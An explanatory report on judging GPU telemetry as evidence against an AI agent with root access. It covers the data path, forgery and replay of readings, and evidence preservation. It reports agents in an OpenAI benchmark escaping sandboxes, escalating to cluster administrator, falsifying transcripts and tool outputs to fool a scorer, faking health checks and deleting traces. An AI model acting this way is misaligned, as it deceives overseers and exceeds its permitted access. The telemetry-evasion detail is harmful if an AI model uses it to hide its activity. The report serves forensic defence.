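# Trustworthiness of GPU telemetry when the AI agent under investigation had administrative access

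## GPU telemetry, its path to the investigator, and administrative access

GPU telemetry is a series of readings over time that show how much memory a graphics processor (GPU) was using, how much power it drew, how hot and busy it was, and which errors occurred. Data-centre operators collect it to find faults and wasted capacity. It can also serve as evidence, because a GPU that holds or runs an AI model normally produces different readings from an unused one.

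This evidence is harder to use when the suspect is an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. Suppose an investigator has reason to think that an agent copied a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and most of what anyone needs to run the model) and started the copy on a certain machine. The telemetry from that machine shows an idle GPU all night. But the agent had administrative access, also called root, which let it change any file, process or setting on the operating system. The software that wrote the telemetry ran under that same operating system, so the investigator could find identical files whether the GPU was idle or the agent had altered the records to make it look idle.

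Whether the investigator can use the records to clear the agent depends on the path each reading took and what the agent could change along it at the time.

### The path of one reading

A reading of one card's power draw at 02:00, for example, begins at a sensor on the card. Software does not determine what the sensor detects, but anyone who can start or stop work on the GPU can change the real power draw, which the sensor then measures correctly.

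The next step is firmware, the card's own software. Recent NVIDIA GPUs contain a small control processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP), which takes over start-up and management work that the driver used to do on the machine's main processor. The GSP does this by default on every generation from Turing onwards, according to *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* in NVIDIA's Linux driver documentation. NVIDIA describes its driver as split between the main processor and the GSP in a note reproduced in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. So the GSP is probably where a power or temperature reading first becomes a number that other software can request.

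The number then passes to the host, the physical or virtual machine whose operating system runs the GPU driver. The kernel driver is the part of that operating system that exchanges commands and data with the card. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the internal workings of the H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. It reports that the GSP communicates only with the kernel driver, so any data that host software gets from the GSP has passed through that driver.

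Programs usually query the driver through NVML, NVIDIA's software library for GPU readings. According to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide*, NVML also underlies nvidia-smi, the command-line tool that prints those readings. An engineer who runs nvidia-smi at 02:00 sees the power figure on a screen, but no record of it exists unless the engineer saves the output.

Lasting records usually come from a metric exporter, a program on the host that publishes GPU readings for a monitoring server to collect. NVIDIA's exporter is built on its Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), a toolkit for monitoring many GPUs at once, and serves the readings at a web address on the host, according to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter*. Each GPU machine needs its own exporter, which can run as a system service or in a container. By default, the exporter runs DCGM's collecting engine inside its own process, according to NVIDIA's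 *Install DCGM Exporter*. Stopping the exporter in that setup also stops the collection.

The last step, storing the readings, normally happens on another machine. NVIDIA pairs the exporter with Prometheus, an open-source monitoring server, and Grafana, which charts the data Prometheus has stored. Prometheus fetches the current readings at regular intervals, normally stamps each sample with the time on its own clock, and adds it to an archive. An investigator is most likely to receive this archive.

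Root access on the host gives control over most of this route. The kernel driver, NVML, nvidia-smi and the exporter are all host software, which root can replace or stop. Firmware is a partial exception. The driver's installer puts the GSP's firmware files on the host's disk, where root can overwrite them. On the H100, however, the driver only delivers the firmware. A security processor on the card checks NVIDIA's signature before it starts the GSP, as Gu and colleagues describe, so an altered file should fail that check.

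Even with a valid signature, the firmware can contain flaws or be an old version that NVIDIA has since revoked, according to the same paper. A setting on the host also determines whether the driver uses the GSP. NVIDIA notes that nvidia-smi displays a firmware version when the GSP is active and "N/A" when it is not. An investigator should check that line, but nvidia-smi is also host software, which the agent could have altered.

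Signed firmware does not protect the rest of the card. In ordinary operation, administrators of the physical machine can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory directly. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode blocks most of this access. Gu and colleagues read the whole 16 MB register space of two H100s four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads per card. In regular mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 fields, in confidential-computing mode. The scan counted only what an outsider could read and does not demonstrate a forgery.

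Confidential computing protects a virtual machine from the physical machine that hosts it. It does not solve the investigator's problem, because the GPU driver runs inside the virtual machine, and an agent with root there controls the driver.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, start from the premise that the H100 has no sealed logging and that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on the card. They sort deployments into four cases by whether the host and the GPU can be trusted. None of the four quite fits an agent that gained root through software. Their harshest case trusts neither the host nor the GPU firmware, because an owner with time and equipment could modify both. An agent that never touched the hardware probably left the GPU firmware intact, even though the host can no longer be trusted. This helps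 the investigator only if some record from the card reaches them without passing through the host.

### What the readings can show about a model

Different readings are relevant to different parts of the accusation. Most of the definitions below come from NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, the reference page for what NVML can read from a card, and the definition of utilisation comes from NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference* header file.

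| Reading | What it measures | What it can show | How an honest reading can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory in use | Memory allocated by all active channels (the queues through which programs send work to the card) | Weights loaded, even when nothing is computing | Where the operating system manages GPU memory, pages often stay allocated after a program ends |
| Process list | Programs with an open compute session, and the memory each one uses | Which program held the model | Covers only the moment of the query |
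| Utilisation | Share of a sample period (1/6 second to 1 second) in which any GPU program was executing | Whether the card was computing | Near zero while a loaded model waits; can be high for a moment when the driver starts |
| Power | Average over one second on most newer cards | Roughly how hard the card was working | Misses work between two queries |
| Energy counter | Total energy since the driver last loaded | Work done between queries | Starts again when the driver reloads |
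| PCIe traffic | Data moved between card and host during 20 milliseconds | Weights on their way into GPU memory | Most queries miss a short transfer |
| Driver error messages | Faults that the driver reports, which NVIDIA numbers as "Xid" events | That a program was using the card when it failed | A run without faults leaves none |

A model with 14 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 28 GB. Loading it onto the card at an assumed 10 GB per second takes 2.8 seconds. By default, nvidia-smi repeats queries every five seconds, according to the manual page reproduced in Arch Linux's *nvidia smi.1*. At that interval, a query has a 56% chance of landing inside the transfer. If the monitoring server collects every 30 seconds, the chance drops to about 9%. Memory in use, by contrast, rises by 28 GB, plus some working space, and stays up until the program releases it, so any query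 in the following hours would show the increase.

Weights can therefore sit in GPU memory while the card computes almost nothing. A model that has loaded and is waiting for its first request shows high memory use, an entry in the process list, utilisation near zero, and power not far above idle. "The GPU was idle" may mean only that utilisation was low, and a stolen model could still be loaded and ready to answer. That model may also be missing from NVML's per-process utilisation figures, which include only processes with some non-zero use in the last sample period. The example configuration in Google Cloud's *NVIDIA Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)* includes a metric labelled "Memory utilization", which measures how busy the card was reading and writing its memory, not how much memory was in use.

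The energy counter is probably the most useful reading for establishing whether somebody ran the model or only loaded it, because it includes all the energy used between collections. Suppose a card draws 70 watts when idle and 600 watts when busy, and the server collects readings once a minute. A ten-second burst of work between two collections might not appear in the power readings, which are momentary, but the energy counter would rise by 9,500 joules in that minute, compared with 4,200 for an idle card. The counter resets whenever the driver reloads, so a value lower than the previous one means the count restarted.

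Untampered readings can also make an innocent agent look guilty. NVIDIA warns that utilisation may look high while the driver initialises on cards with error-correcting memory, because the card is scrubbing that memory, so a spike right after a restart is weak evidence that a model was running. On machines where the operating system manages the GPU's memory as part of its own, it may hold on to pages after a program has ended or use GPU memory when ordinary memory runs short. The memory figure on these machines always depends on the operating system's accounting.

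The driver and the card keep some records separately from the exporter. The driver keeps a buffer of recent power, utilisation and clock samples. The card has a small permanent memory, the infoROM, which holds lifetime error totals and a "blackbox" object. NVML can also report the total seconds the card has spent with a driver loaded. These records survive the deletion of the exporter's files, and the infoROM survives a reinstalled operating system. But NVML reads them through the host's driver, and the timestamps on the buffered samples come from the host's clock, which root can set.

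### Four levels of access

"The agent had root" does not settle what it could alter, because root on what matters a good deal.

The narrowest form of administrative access is root inside a container, an isolated software environment that shares the host's kernel but has its own files and processes. An agent with this access can replace the container's copy of nvidia-smi and mislead anyone who runs it there. It cannot alter the driver or an exporter running elsewhere on the machine unless the operator gave the container wide privileges or the agent broke out into the host (a container escape).

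Root access on the host gives control of the driver and all software above it on that machine, but not, by itself, of samples already stored on a separate monitoring server.

A cluster is a group of machines managed together, often by a system called Kubernetes. A cluster administrator can usually obtain root on any host in it. An administrator of the cluster or cloud account may also be able to change the record without touching the GPU machine. In Google Cloud's example, the list of metrics to collect is in a configuration object that belongs to the cluster, and the exporter's container can only read it. Removing a metric from that list would stop its collection while the exporter kept running. If the monitoring server runs in the same cluster or account, the archive is also exposed to the administrator.

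The remaining level of access is control of the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on a server's board that monitors and manages the hardware. Gu and colleagues treat it as a way for an attacker to query or change GPU settings without going through the host's operating system. On many servers, the BMC can also restart the machine into a different operating system. This amounts to root access on the host, though getting it this way is slower and easier to notice.

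The table assumes an ordinary container with no escape, and an agent that holds no credentials beyond the level named.

| Step of the path | Root inside a container | Root on the host | Administrator of cluster or cloud account | Control of the management controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and counters on the card | No, though it can change the real load | Counters: yes, outside confidential-computing mode | By way of root on the host | Some card settings, and power to the machine |
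| GPU firmware | No | Can switch the GSP off or install another signed version; altered code should fail the check | By way of root on the host | Possibly another signed version |
| Kernel driver | No | Yes | By way of root on the host | Only by restarting into another system |
| NVML and nvidia-smi | Only the container's own copies | Yes | By way of root on the host | Only by restarting into another system |
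| Metric exporter | Only if it runs in that container | Yes | Yes, including the list of metrics | Only by restarting into another system |
| Monitoring server and archive | No | New samples from that host; stored ones stay out of reach | Yes, if they run in the same cluster or account | No stored samples |

Having one of these levels of access does not necessarily give an agent the others. A cloud customer with full control of an account generally has no access to the BMC, which the cloud provider reserves. Someone who controls the BMC of one server may be unable to reach the archive. Credentials left on a machine matter at least as much as the formal level of access. If an engineer left a password for the monitoring server on a host, an agent on that host can reach the archive, even if the table shows no archive access for its level.

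### The least protected step

A reading is only as trustworthy as the least protected step it passed through. In terms of probability, the chance that the whole path was intact cannot exceed the chance that its weakest step was:

P(all steps intact) ≤ min over i of P(step i intact)

An investigator who is 99% sure of the firmware, 95% sure of the archive and 60% sure that nobody had altered the driver can be at most 60% sure of the whole path, and better protection for the archive does not raise that limit. Agreement between nvidia-smi and the exporter also adds little, because both take their figures from the same driver, and altering it could make both wrong in the same way.

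Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, note that a GPU's operator controls the software that reads the NVML counters. The operator could therefore report invented values, or replay old readings from permitted work while hidden work ran. An agent with root on the host could do the same for as long as it keeps that access. Gargiulo and Kulp argue that no improvement in the analysis of the readings can detect this. That seems right if the analysis has only the replayed readings, but an investigator normally has other records to compare them with.

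The most valuable of those are out-of-band records, which equipment produces and carries without depending on the host's operating system. Sources include a power meter in the rack and a BMC that reads its own sensors. An in-band record is one that software on the host produced or carried, and it remains in-band wherever it is stored. A Prometheus archive on a well-guarded server in another building still consists of in-band records, because every number in it came from the exporter on the suspect host.

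Out-of-band records bypass the host's software but provide less detail. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and recorded five-second traces at 10 million samples per second. Using only these traces, they distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in their classifier's training data. But the probe responds only to changes in current. It can't read memory, and would be poor at detecting weights that are stored on a card but not in use. It also has to be installed before an incident, and for most incidents nobody will have done so.

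Most investigators will have the archive, where samples collected before the compromise are more trustworthy than those collected after it. Suppose the monitoring server collected a sample at 02:00 and the agent gained root on the host at 02:40. Every step in the path was intact when the 02:00 sample passed through, and the copy left the machine before the agent could touch it. That sample remains trustworthy as long as the agent could not reach the archive afterwards. A 03:00 sample from the same exporter, stored in the same file, may also be accurate, but the investigator can no longer rely on the path to establish that. If the investigator knows only that the compromise happened between 01:30 and 02:40, the 02:00 sample is in doubt as well.

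## What AI agents have done to records of their own activity

An agent with root access could falsify GPU readings, but the investigator also needs some idea of how likely it is to do so. The most detailed evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the agents falsified transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning, its commands and the outputs it received. None of the evidence concerns GPU readings.

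### The break-in and the access the agents gained

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of secret data, from the program it attacks. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Many agents discovered that they could leave one another messages on Artifactory, the server that supplied their software packages.

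METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual cyber safeguards.

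OpenAI's own technical report gives the dates when the agents gained access to OpenAI's systems. The last column below is an inference from that access and does not mean that agents changed those records.

| Time (UTC) | Access | Records this put within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Root on the virtual machine that ran an agent's sandbox | The outputs of the agent's own commands |
| 13 July, 08:46 | Administrator rights on Artifactory, through a forged token | The message board |
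| 19 July, 14:43 | 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool | Possibly the data those sensors send |
| 19 July, 15:59 | Root on a worker node, one of the machines in a cluster | Anything that software on the node recorded |
| 19 July | Administrator of the cluster | Records kept on any machine in the cluster |

Agents went from a sandbox to control of a cluster in ten days. If that cluster had contained GPU machines, the agents could have accessed their drivers and metric exporters on 19 July.

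The sensor credentials matter because an investigator would normally treat a security monitoring tool as a source of evidence independent of the agent. OpenAI does not report that any agent used the credentials to interfere with monitoring. The alert that started OpenAI's response came from the same tool at 12:03 that day, more than two and a half hours before the agents read the credentials, so the agents could not have used them to alter the alert.

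OpenAI's timeline also shows that the pods (groups of containers) and storage volumes that agents had created in the cluster were deleted at 17:11 on 19 July. OpenAI does not say who or what deleted them, and its responders did not begin stopping the evaluation until 17:37. If agents did, they removed traces of their own access, whether they meant to hide anything or were just tidying up.

### Why the agents wanted false records

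Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag without attacking anything. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and as far as METR could tell, an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

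The agents put a great deal of work into deceiving a reader that did not exist. An investigator therefore can't rule out a motive to falsify GPU readings just because nobody was looking at them. The motive depends on whether the agent thought a person or program might look.

In the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about altering their transcripts always meant to mislead the scorer rather than people. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. I don't find this very reassuring for a case of stolen weights, where the agent would have people to hide from.

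 Some agents in this incident did mislead people, though rarely: one submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description.

METR also found that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, including how to fake the health checks that OpenAI's infrastructure performed. A health check reports the state of a machine, much as GPU telemetry does, so this is probably the closest the incident came to falsified telemetry. In the examples METR saw, the agents were short-sighted and worked around a check when it blocked their next step.

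Agents with unsolvable tasks had to hide the calculated flag and also needed a transcript of a successful attack that had never happened. One agent considered writing a complete false log, detailed enough that the scorer might choose it over the real one. An agent could invent GPU readings in the same way, so even readings that make an agent look guilty may be false.

An agent can falsify a record without trying to deceive anyone. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a local social media site with a particular "updated" time. The interface offered no way to set the time, so the agent gained root access and changed it, and it received a reward for doing so.

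### What METR and Redwood examined

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices in late July and August. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' unedited reasoning. OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching the ExploitGym runs of 7 to 13 July for the message board's address.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), far too much for three people to read. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol go through every transcript and pick out passages that showed a given behaviour, then checked some of the results by hand. They found that:

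- at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts;
- at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, meaning that the recorded command or its output was not the real one;
- all the falsified calls they found were small, obvious tests;
- no agent, as far as they could see, had managed to edit its transcript retroactively by 13 July.

The first two figures are probably too low. Under looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of manipulating the scorer, the share of interested agents was around 50%. An earlier search for deception had missed all the falsified tool calls, and the later search designed to find them still missed some, including those of the agent that founded the message board. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it gave a misleading account of what it read.

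The 7% also comes from an unusual group of agents. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands, but METR's transcripts come almost entirely from those that found the board, where other agents were handing out tools for tampering. If there were 20,000 runs and no agent outside METR's set falsified anything, the rate across all runs would be 96 / 20,000, or about 0.5%. Nobody has published a search of the remaining runs, so this figure only illustrates how much the choice of group matters.

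Test conditions probably also raised the rate. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when they ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI did not measure tampering with records separately.

For these reasons, an investigator should not take 7% as the chance that a particular agent falsified a particular GPU record. The incident shows that current agents will try to falsify records when they have a motive and the access. It also suggests that agents which share tools should not count as independent cases, because at least 30 had falsified tool calls by the end of 9 July, the day one agent published a reusable method.

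### How the false outputs came about, and what gave them away

On the afternoon of 9 July, an agent announced that it could add forged text in front of a command's real output. Early on 11 July, another found a way to suppress the real output. Later that morning, agents could run one command while the transcript showed a different one. To do any of this, the agents had to break out of the container and interfere with the software that carried out their commands.

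The tests left traces. In one, the transcript shows a command that should print "REAL" and then pause, but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" and the command returned immediately. Even with a more believable output, the missing pause would have been suspicious. The method also could not hide the steps that agents took to prepare the falsification, which appear in the transcripts. Several agents apparently crashed their own runs while experimenting, so a sudden end to a record can also be a sign of tampering.

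Changing what a transcript already contained was much harder. Some agents edited or deleted log files inside their containers, but those edits did not affect the transcripts METR received, which a separate mechanism produced. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, notes in a shorter post of the same title that the agents realised this and tried anyway. An altered local log can therefore be evidence of attempted tampering even when the main record is intact.

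Some agents hoped to trigger a container reset, which would have wiped the recent part of their transcripts. METR saw no sign that any of them succeeded, but a successful reset could have erased the evidence. Resets also happened without any agent intending them, so a gap in a transcript is weak evidence of tampering. METR estimates that these unintended resets removed around 3–4% of the activity of agents that had found the board.

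The message board helped expose those gaps. METR took 100 messages at random and looked for the moment an agent wrote each one. It found the exact command for 93. Two others came from periods that a reset had wiped from the transcript, and the investigators could tell the transcript was incomplete because the messages had survived elsewhere.

### OpenAI's statement about its logs

OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate tool trajectories, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. At first, this seems to conflict with METR's 96 transcripts containing false commands or outputs.

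The two accounts are consistent on retroactive editing, since neither reports a successful case. They are also consistent on the false outputs if OpenAI means that no agent altered the log itself. The agents interfered before the output reached the log, which recorded what it received. That reading is slightly strained, though, because "tool trajectories" would normally include those outputs.

Another possibility is that OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record that the falsification did not affect. METR, however, guesses that a scorer that read transcripts would have used the same kind METR had. For graders, the statement may be true because none of them read transcripts in this evaluation. The question remains open because OpenAI does not specify which logs it means, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

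METR's finding is better supported than OpenAI's statement because METR gives a count and concrete examples. OpenAI's statement is best read as an assurance about how it stored the logs. Similarly, a GPU monitoring archive that no agent touched could still hold false readings from a compromised exporter.

The agents' reasoning was a better guide. OpenAI says that the models' reasoning was highly explicit about their attempts to deceive, and METR found no evidence of agents manipulating their reasoning to fool the scorer. An investigator with a trustworthy copy of an agent's reasoning might therefore find a plan to falsify telemetry there, even if the telemetry looks normal.

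### Whether better tampering could have escaped notice

All the falsified calls that METR found were easy to spot, but that would also be true if the investigators could find only the clumsy ones. METR accepts that sufficiently successful tampering might be impossible to detect from a transcript. However, it argues that the tests it saw were far less severe than tampering that erases its own evidence, and that if agents had gone that far, some cases of intermediate severity should have turned up.

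How much this argument proves depends on how likely the investigators were to find such cases. Let *h* be the probability, before the search, that some agent had tampered and erased the evidence, and let *d* be the probability that the search would then have found intermediate cases. Assume for simplicity that such cases would occur only on the way to success. After a search that finds none, the probability of hidden tampering is:

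P(hidden tampering | no intermediate cases found) = h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)]

If *h* is 10% and *d* is 80%, the result is about 2%. If *d* is only 30%, the result is about 7%, so the search has lowered the probability only slightly from 10%.

*d* was probably fairly high for 7 to 13 July. The agents developed their methods in stages, shared them on the board and tested them repeatedly, often losing their own runs as a result. An agent that erased its own transcript would still have left its messages on the board and in the transcripts of agents that read them. But the search missed some falsified calls that the agents had made no effort to disguise, and METR did not thoroughly check the board for claims of more ambitious success. The agents also moved quickly, going from suppressing an output to replacing the whole command in about seven hours on 11 July.

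The argument is much weaker after 13 July. Cluster administrator rights could have given direct access to previously inaccessible records, without a series of visible experiments. METR did not have the transcripts from that period.

An investigator who finds no failed attempts to tamper with GPU telemetry has learned less than METR did from its transcripts. OpenAI's agents had trouble editing their transcripts because the real ones were outside their reach. An agent with root on a GPU host can affect new readings without any further break-in, so it might leave few or no failed attempts.

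### The late copy of the message board

The board was METR's main check on the transcripts, but OpenAI did not copy it until 20 July. METR notes that agents had administrator permissions on the cluster running Artifactory by 19 July and could probably have deleted or edited messages. It considers a material change unlikely because the deletion attempts it saw had failed and agents had little reason to try.

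The messages were exposed for longer than that one day. OpenAI dates the forged Artifactory administrator token to the morning of 13 July, and METR does not know how, if at all, agents used their administrator credentials that day. Messages from 9 July were therefore written before the agents had this access, but then stayed for about a week on a server that agents could control.

METR's test started with 100 messages in the copy and traced them back to transcripts. This is a good way to find invented messages, but it cannot find deleted ones. To find those, an investigator would start from the transcripts and check that every message an agent successfully posted is still in the copy.

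METR built a second set of messages from the transcripts for another purpose. It contained about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, while the copy contained just over 70,000 messages and files. METR attributes the difference mostly to messages that agents tried and failed to post, and partly to duplicates. That is plausible, but deleted messages would also widen the difference, and METR does not report a check that distinguishes them from failed posts.

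The same doubt applies to GPU samples stored before a compromise, if the agent could reach the archive before somebody made a safe copy.

### Other incidents, and the lack of a GPU case

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes deliberately permissive tests, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. The technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), covers 122 attempts at two cyber challenges between 25 and 28 July and reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI believes the actions caused no real-world harm.

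The 19 actions came from 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The 8% rate is close to METR's 7%, but the two aren't comparable because AISI counted actions against outsiders and METR counted falsified records. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", but that phrase is too broad to establish that an agent tampered with a log.

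What first alerted AISI was a set of unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Network equipment can keep an out-of-band record of such traffic.

Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. These cases make it more plausible that an agent could gain the access needed to alter telemetry, but they do not show how often agents tamper with it.

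Neither METR nor OpenAI describes an agent falsifying GPU telemetry. The reasons to take the possibility seriously are that agents have falsified another kind of record, and that GPU readings are easier to reach from a compromised host than OpenAI's transcripts were.

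## Establishing what the agent could reach, and preserving evidence

An investigator needs to know which GPU records the agent could change, and since when. Working this out can take days, but some of the evidence lasts only minutes. Based on OpenAI's timeline, some of the pods deleted from its cluster on 19 July had probably existed for little more than half an hour. One person should therefore start copying records immediately while another works out what the agent could access.

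### What the agent held

The first task is to list everything the agent could have used to get into another system. This includes passwords, tokens, keys, mounts (parts of the host's disk that a container can see), service accounts (identities that programs use to log in to a cluster or cloud) and network paths to other machines. Each entry needs to show when the agent gained and lost access to the item, with evidence for both times. Access to a password begins when the agent could first have read it, even if no log shows the agent using it.

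Investigators can easily make this list too short. In July, agents obtained some credentials that were not stored in any file. Hugging Face's cloud machines could request temporary credentials, so an agent running commands on those machines could request them too. Agents also got credentials from each other. At 09:41 on 10 July, an agent posted 14 valid Hugging Face credentials on the message board, and any agent that read the board could then use them.

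Shared credentials also make it harder to tell agents apart. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same Artifactory credential by design, so a log entry with that credential does not show which agent made the request.

Failed attempts belong on the list too. One agent obtained a Hugging Face node's credentials and could read that node's details, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. A refusal shows only that one attempt failed at one time. On 19 July, for example, one pod failed to mount a copy of a node's disk, but a second pod succeeded shortly afterwards.

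### When administrative access began and ended

The investigator next divides the timeline into the periods before, during and after administrative access. The exact start of access is usually unknown, so it is safer to treat the start as an interval. The interval runs from the last moment when reliable evidence shows the agent without root to the first event that required root. If there is no such evidence, the interval begins when the agent first ran anything on the machine.

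OpenAI's Artifactory server shows how wide this interval can be. Agents obtained ordinary access tokens at 16:03 on 9 July, and their later attempts to become administrators failed. The first confirmed administrator token after that dates from 08:46 on 13 July. That token only establishes the latest possible start of administrator access, so from these two entries alone, access could have begun at any time in the almost three days and 17 hours between them. OpenAI's own logs can probably narrow this down.

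An agent may have reached a node before its first confirmed root access. On 19 July, agents had taken tokens from files on a compromised worker machine by 14:43, 76 minutes before the first confirmed root access to a node. OpenAI does not say whether the worker machine was that node. An investigator who can't rule this out should treat the node as possibly compromised from 14:43 or earlier.

Evidence for the earliest start should come from outside the suspect host. An agent with root access can edit the host's login records, including those from before the escalation, so a clean record proves little.

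The "after" period begins only once someone has rebuilt the machine from clean software and replaced every key the agent could have read. Deleting the agent's account does not end the period of access, because an altered driver or a stolen key keeps working after the agent has logged out. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory's storage open to anyone, and used it to become administrators again.

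The cycle can also repeat on the same system. Agents had administrator access to Artifactory from 26 June until OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, and they had regained that access by 13 July.

### How reach spreads through a GPU cluster

A privileged container has much wider access to the host's devices than an ordinary one, and root inside it often has nearly the same power as root on the host. Operators sometimes run monitoring software in privileged containers because it has to read the hardware.

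Software flaws can also let an agent escape an ordinary container. In 2025 and 2026, researchers used GPU workloads to gain root on the host by exploiting errors in NVIDIA's software for connecting containers to GPUs. They also did so by combining flipped bits in GPU memory with memory-safety errors in NVIDIA's driver, as heise online's *GPUBreach* reports. The bit-flip attack was demonstrated on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, and error-correcting memory helps to prevent it. The investigator should record which driver, container software and kernel version the host was running, and whether error correction was on. The kernel version matters because OpenAI's agents gained root on a node through a recently published Linux flaw.

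An agent with root access to a host may also be able to reach the rest of its Kubernetes cluster. Each machine in the cluster holds credentials for the cluster's control system, and the pods on it often have their own service-account tokens. An agent with root can read all of these, but the access they give depends on their permissions. At Hugging Face, an agent used one worker's token to read the credential for an access-management tool. That tool listed about 54 Kubernetes destinations and let the agent view a cluster's inventory with administrator rights. OpenAI says agents went from running code in a single pod to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

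If the monitoring server runs in the same cluster, an agent with root on the server's machine can change the archive without cluster administrator rights. The investigator should find out which machine that was. If the suspect GPU workload ran on it too, an agent with root there could change both the new readings and the stored ones.

### Sorting telemetry by control domain

The third task is to group the telemetry sources by control domain, a set of systems that one set of credentials or one compromise is enough to control. The *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), still a draft according to NIST's *Log Management*, advises organisations to keep an inventory of their log sources and of the systems that transmit and store logs. This inventory is a good starting point, although it may leave out GPU telemetry,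 which operators often collect for performance rather than security.

A source counts as "reached" if the agent had enough access to change it, whether or not it did so. It counts as "not reached" only if there is good evidence that every path was closed. Everything else is "possibly reached".

Suppose an agent gained root on a GPU host between 01:30 and 02:40, and its first confirmed use of cluster administrator rights was at 03:10. Prometheus runs on another machine in the same cluster and sends a backup to a separate storage account every midnight. The agent could not reach any telemetry source before 01:30.

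| Telemetry source | Control domain | 01:30–02:40 | 02:40–03:10 | From 03:10 | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New readings from the driver and exporter | Host | Possibly reached | Reached | Reached | Evidence that narrows the time of escalation |
| Prometheus archive | Cluster | Possibly reached | Possibly reached | Reached | Access logs kept outside the cluster |
| BMC records | Server management | Possibly reached | Possibly reached | Possibly reached | Whether the host could send the BMC administrator commands |
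| Cloud activity log | Cloud account | Possibly reached | Possibly reached | Possibly reached | What the host's cloud credentials allowed |
| Midnight backup | Separate storage account | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | That the cluster held no credential able to change old backups |
| Rack power meter | Building | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | That its network was separate from the cluster's |

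Stored readings need two checks. If *t* is the time when the monitoring server collected a reading and *c* is the time when someone made a safe copy, the reading is protected only if:

the host was out of reach at *t*, and the archive was out of reach from *t* to *c*

A reading from 00:30 passes the first check, because the host was still intact. But if nobody copied the archive until 09:00, the agent had almost six hours to change that reading. A reading from 23:30 the previous evening is also in the midnight backup, so the investigator can compare the two versions. If the archive matches the backup for the hours before midnight, the agent probably did not change those readings, though it could still have changed later ones.

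### Copying the outside records first

The second check becomes harder to pass the longer the agent can reach the archive, which is the main reason to copy records held outside the suspect machine first.

If the agent can still reach the Prometheus archive, the archive could disappear at any moment, which is a reason to copy it before the suspect machine's disk. This departs slightly from the usual advice. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) recommends starting with the evidence that disappears soonest. Its example order runs from the processor's registers, through memory, temporary files and disks, to remote logs and finally archival media, which would put the Prometheus archive after the disk.

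NIST's 2006 *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* also ranks sources by their likely value and the effort of collecting them. Copies stored outside the suspect machine do well by both measures. Copying an archive often takes little work, and it leaves the suspect machine untouched. A team can also avoid having to choose which source to collect first by working on several machines in parallel, as Brezinski and Killalea suggest.

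The investigator should put the copy in storage that the agent has never been able to reach, using credentials that have never been on the affected systems. On the same day, the investigator should extend the retention period of the remaining logs, because monitoring servers and cloud services delete old records on a schedule, often after a few weeks. Keeping them longer costs little. According to NIST's log guide, organisations should decide in advance how they would carry out an order to preserve particular records.

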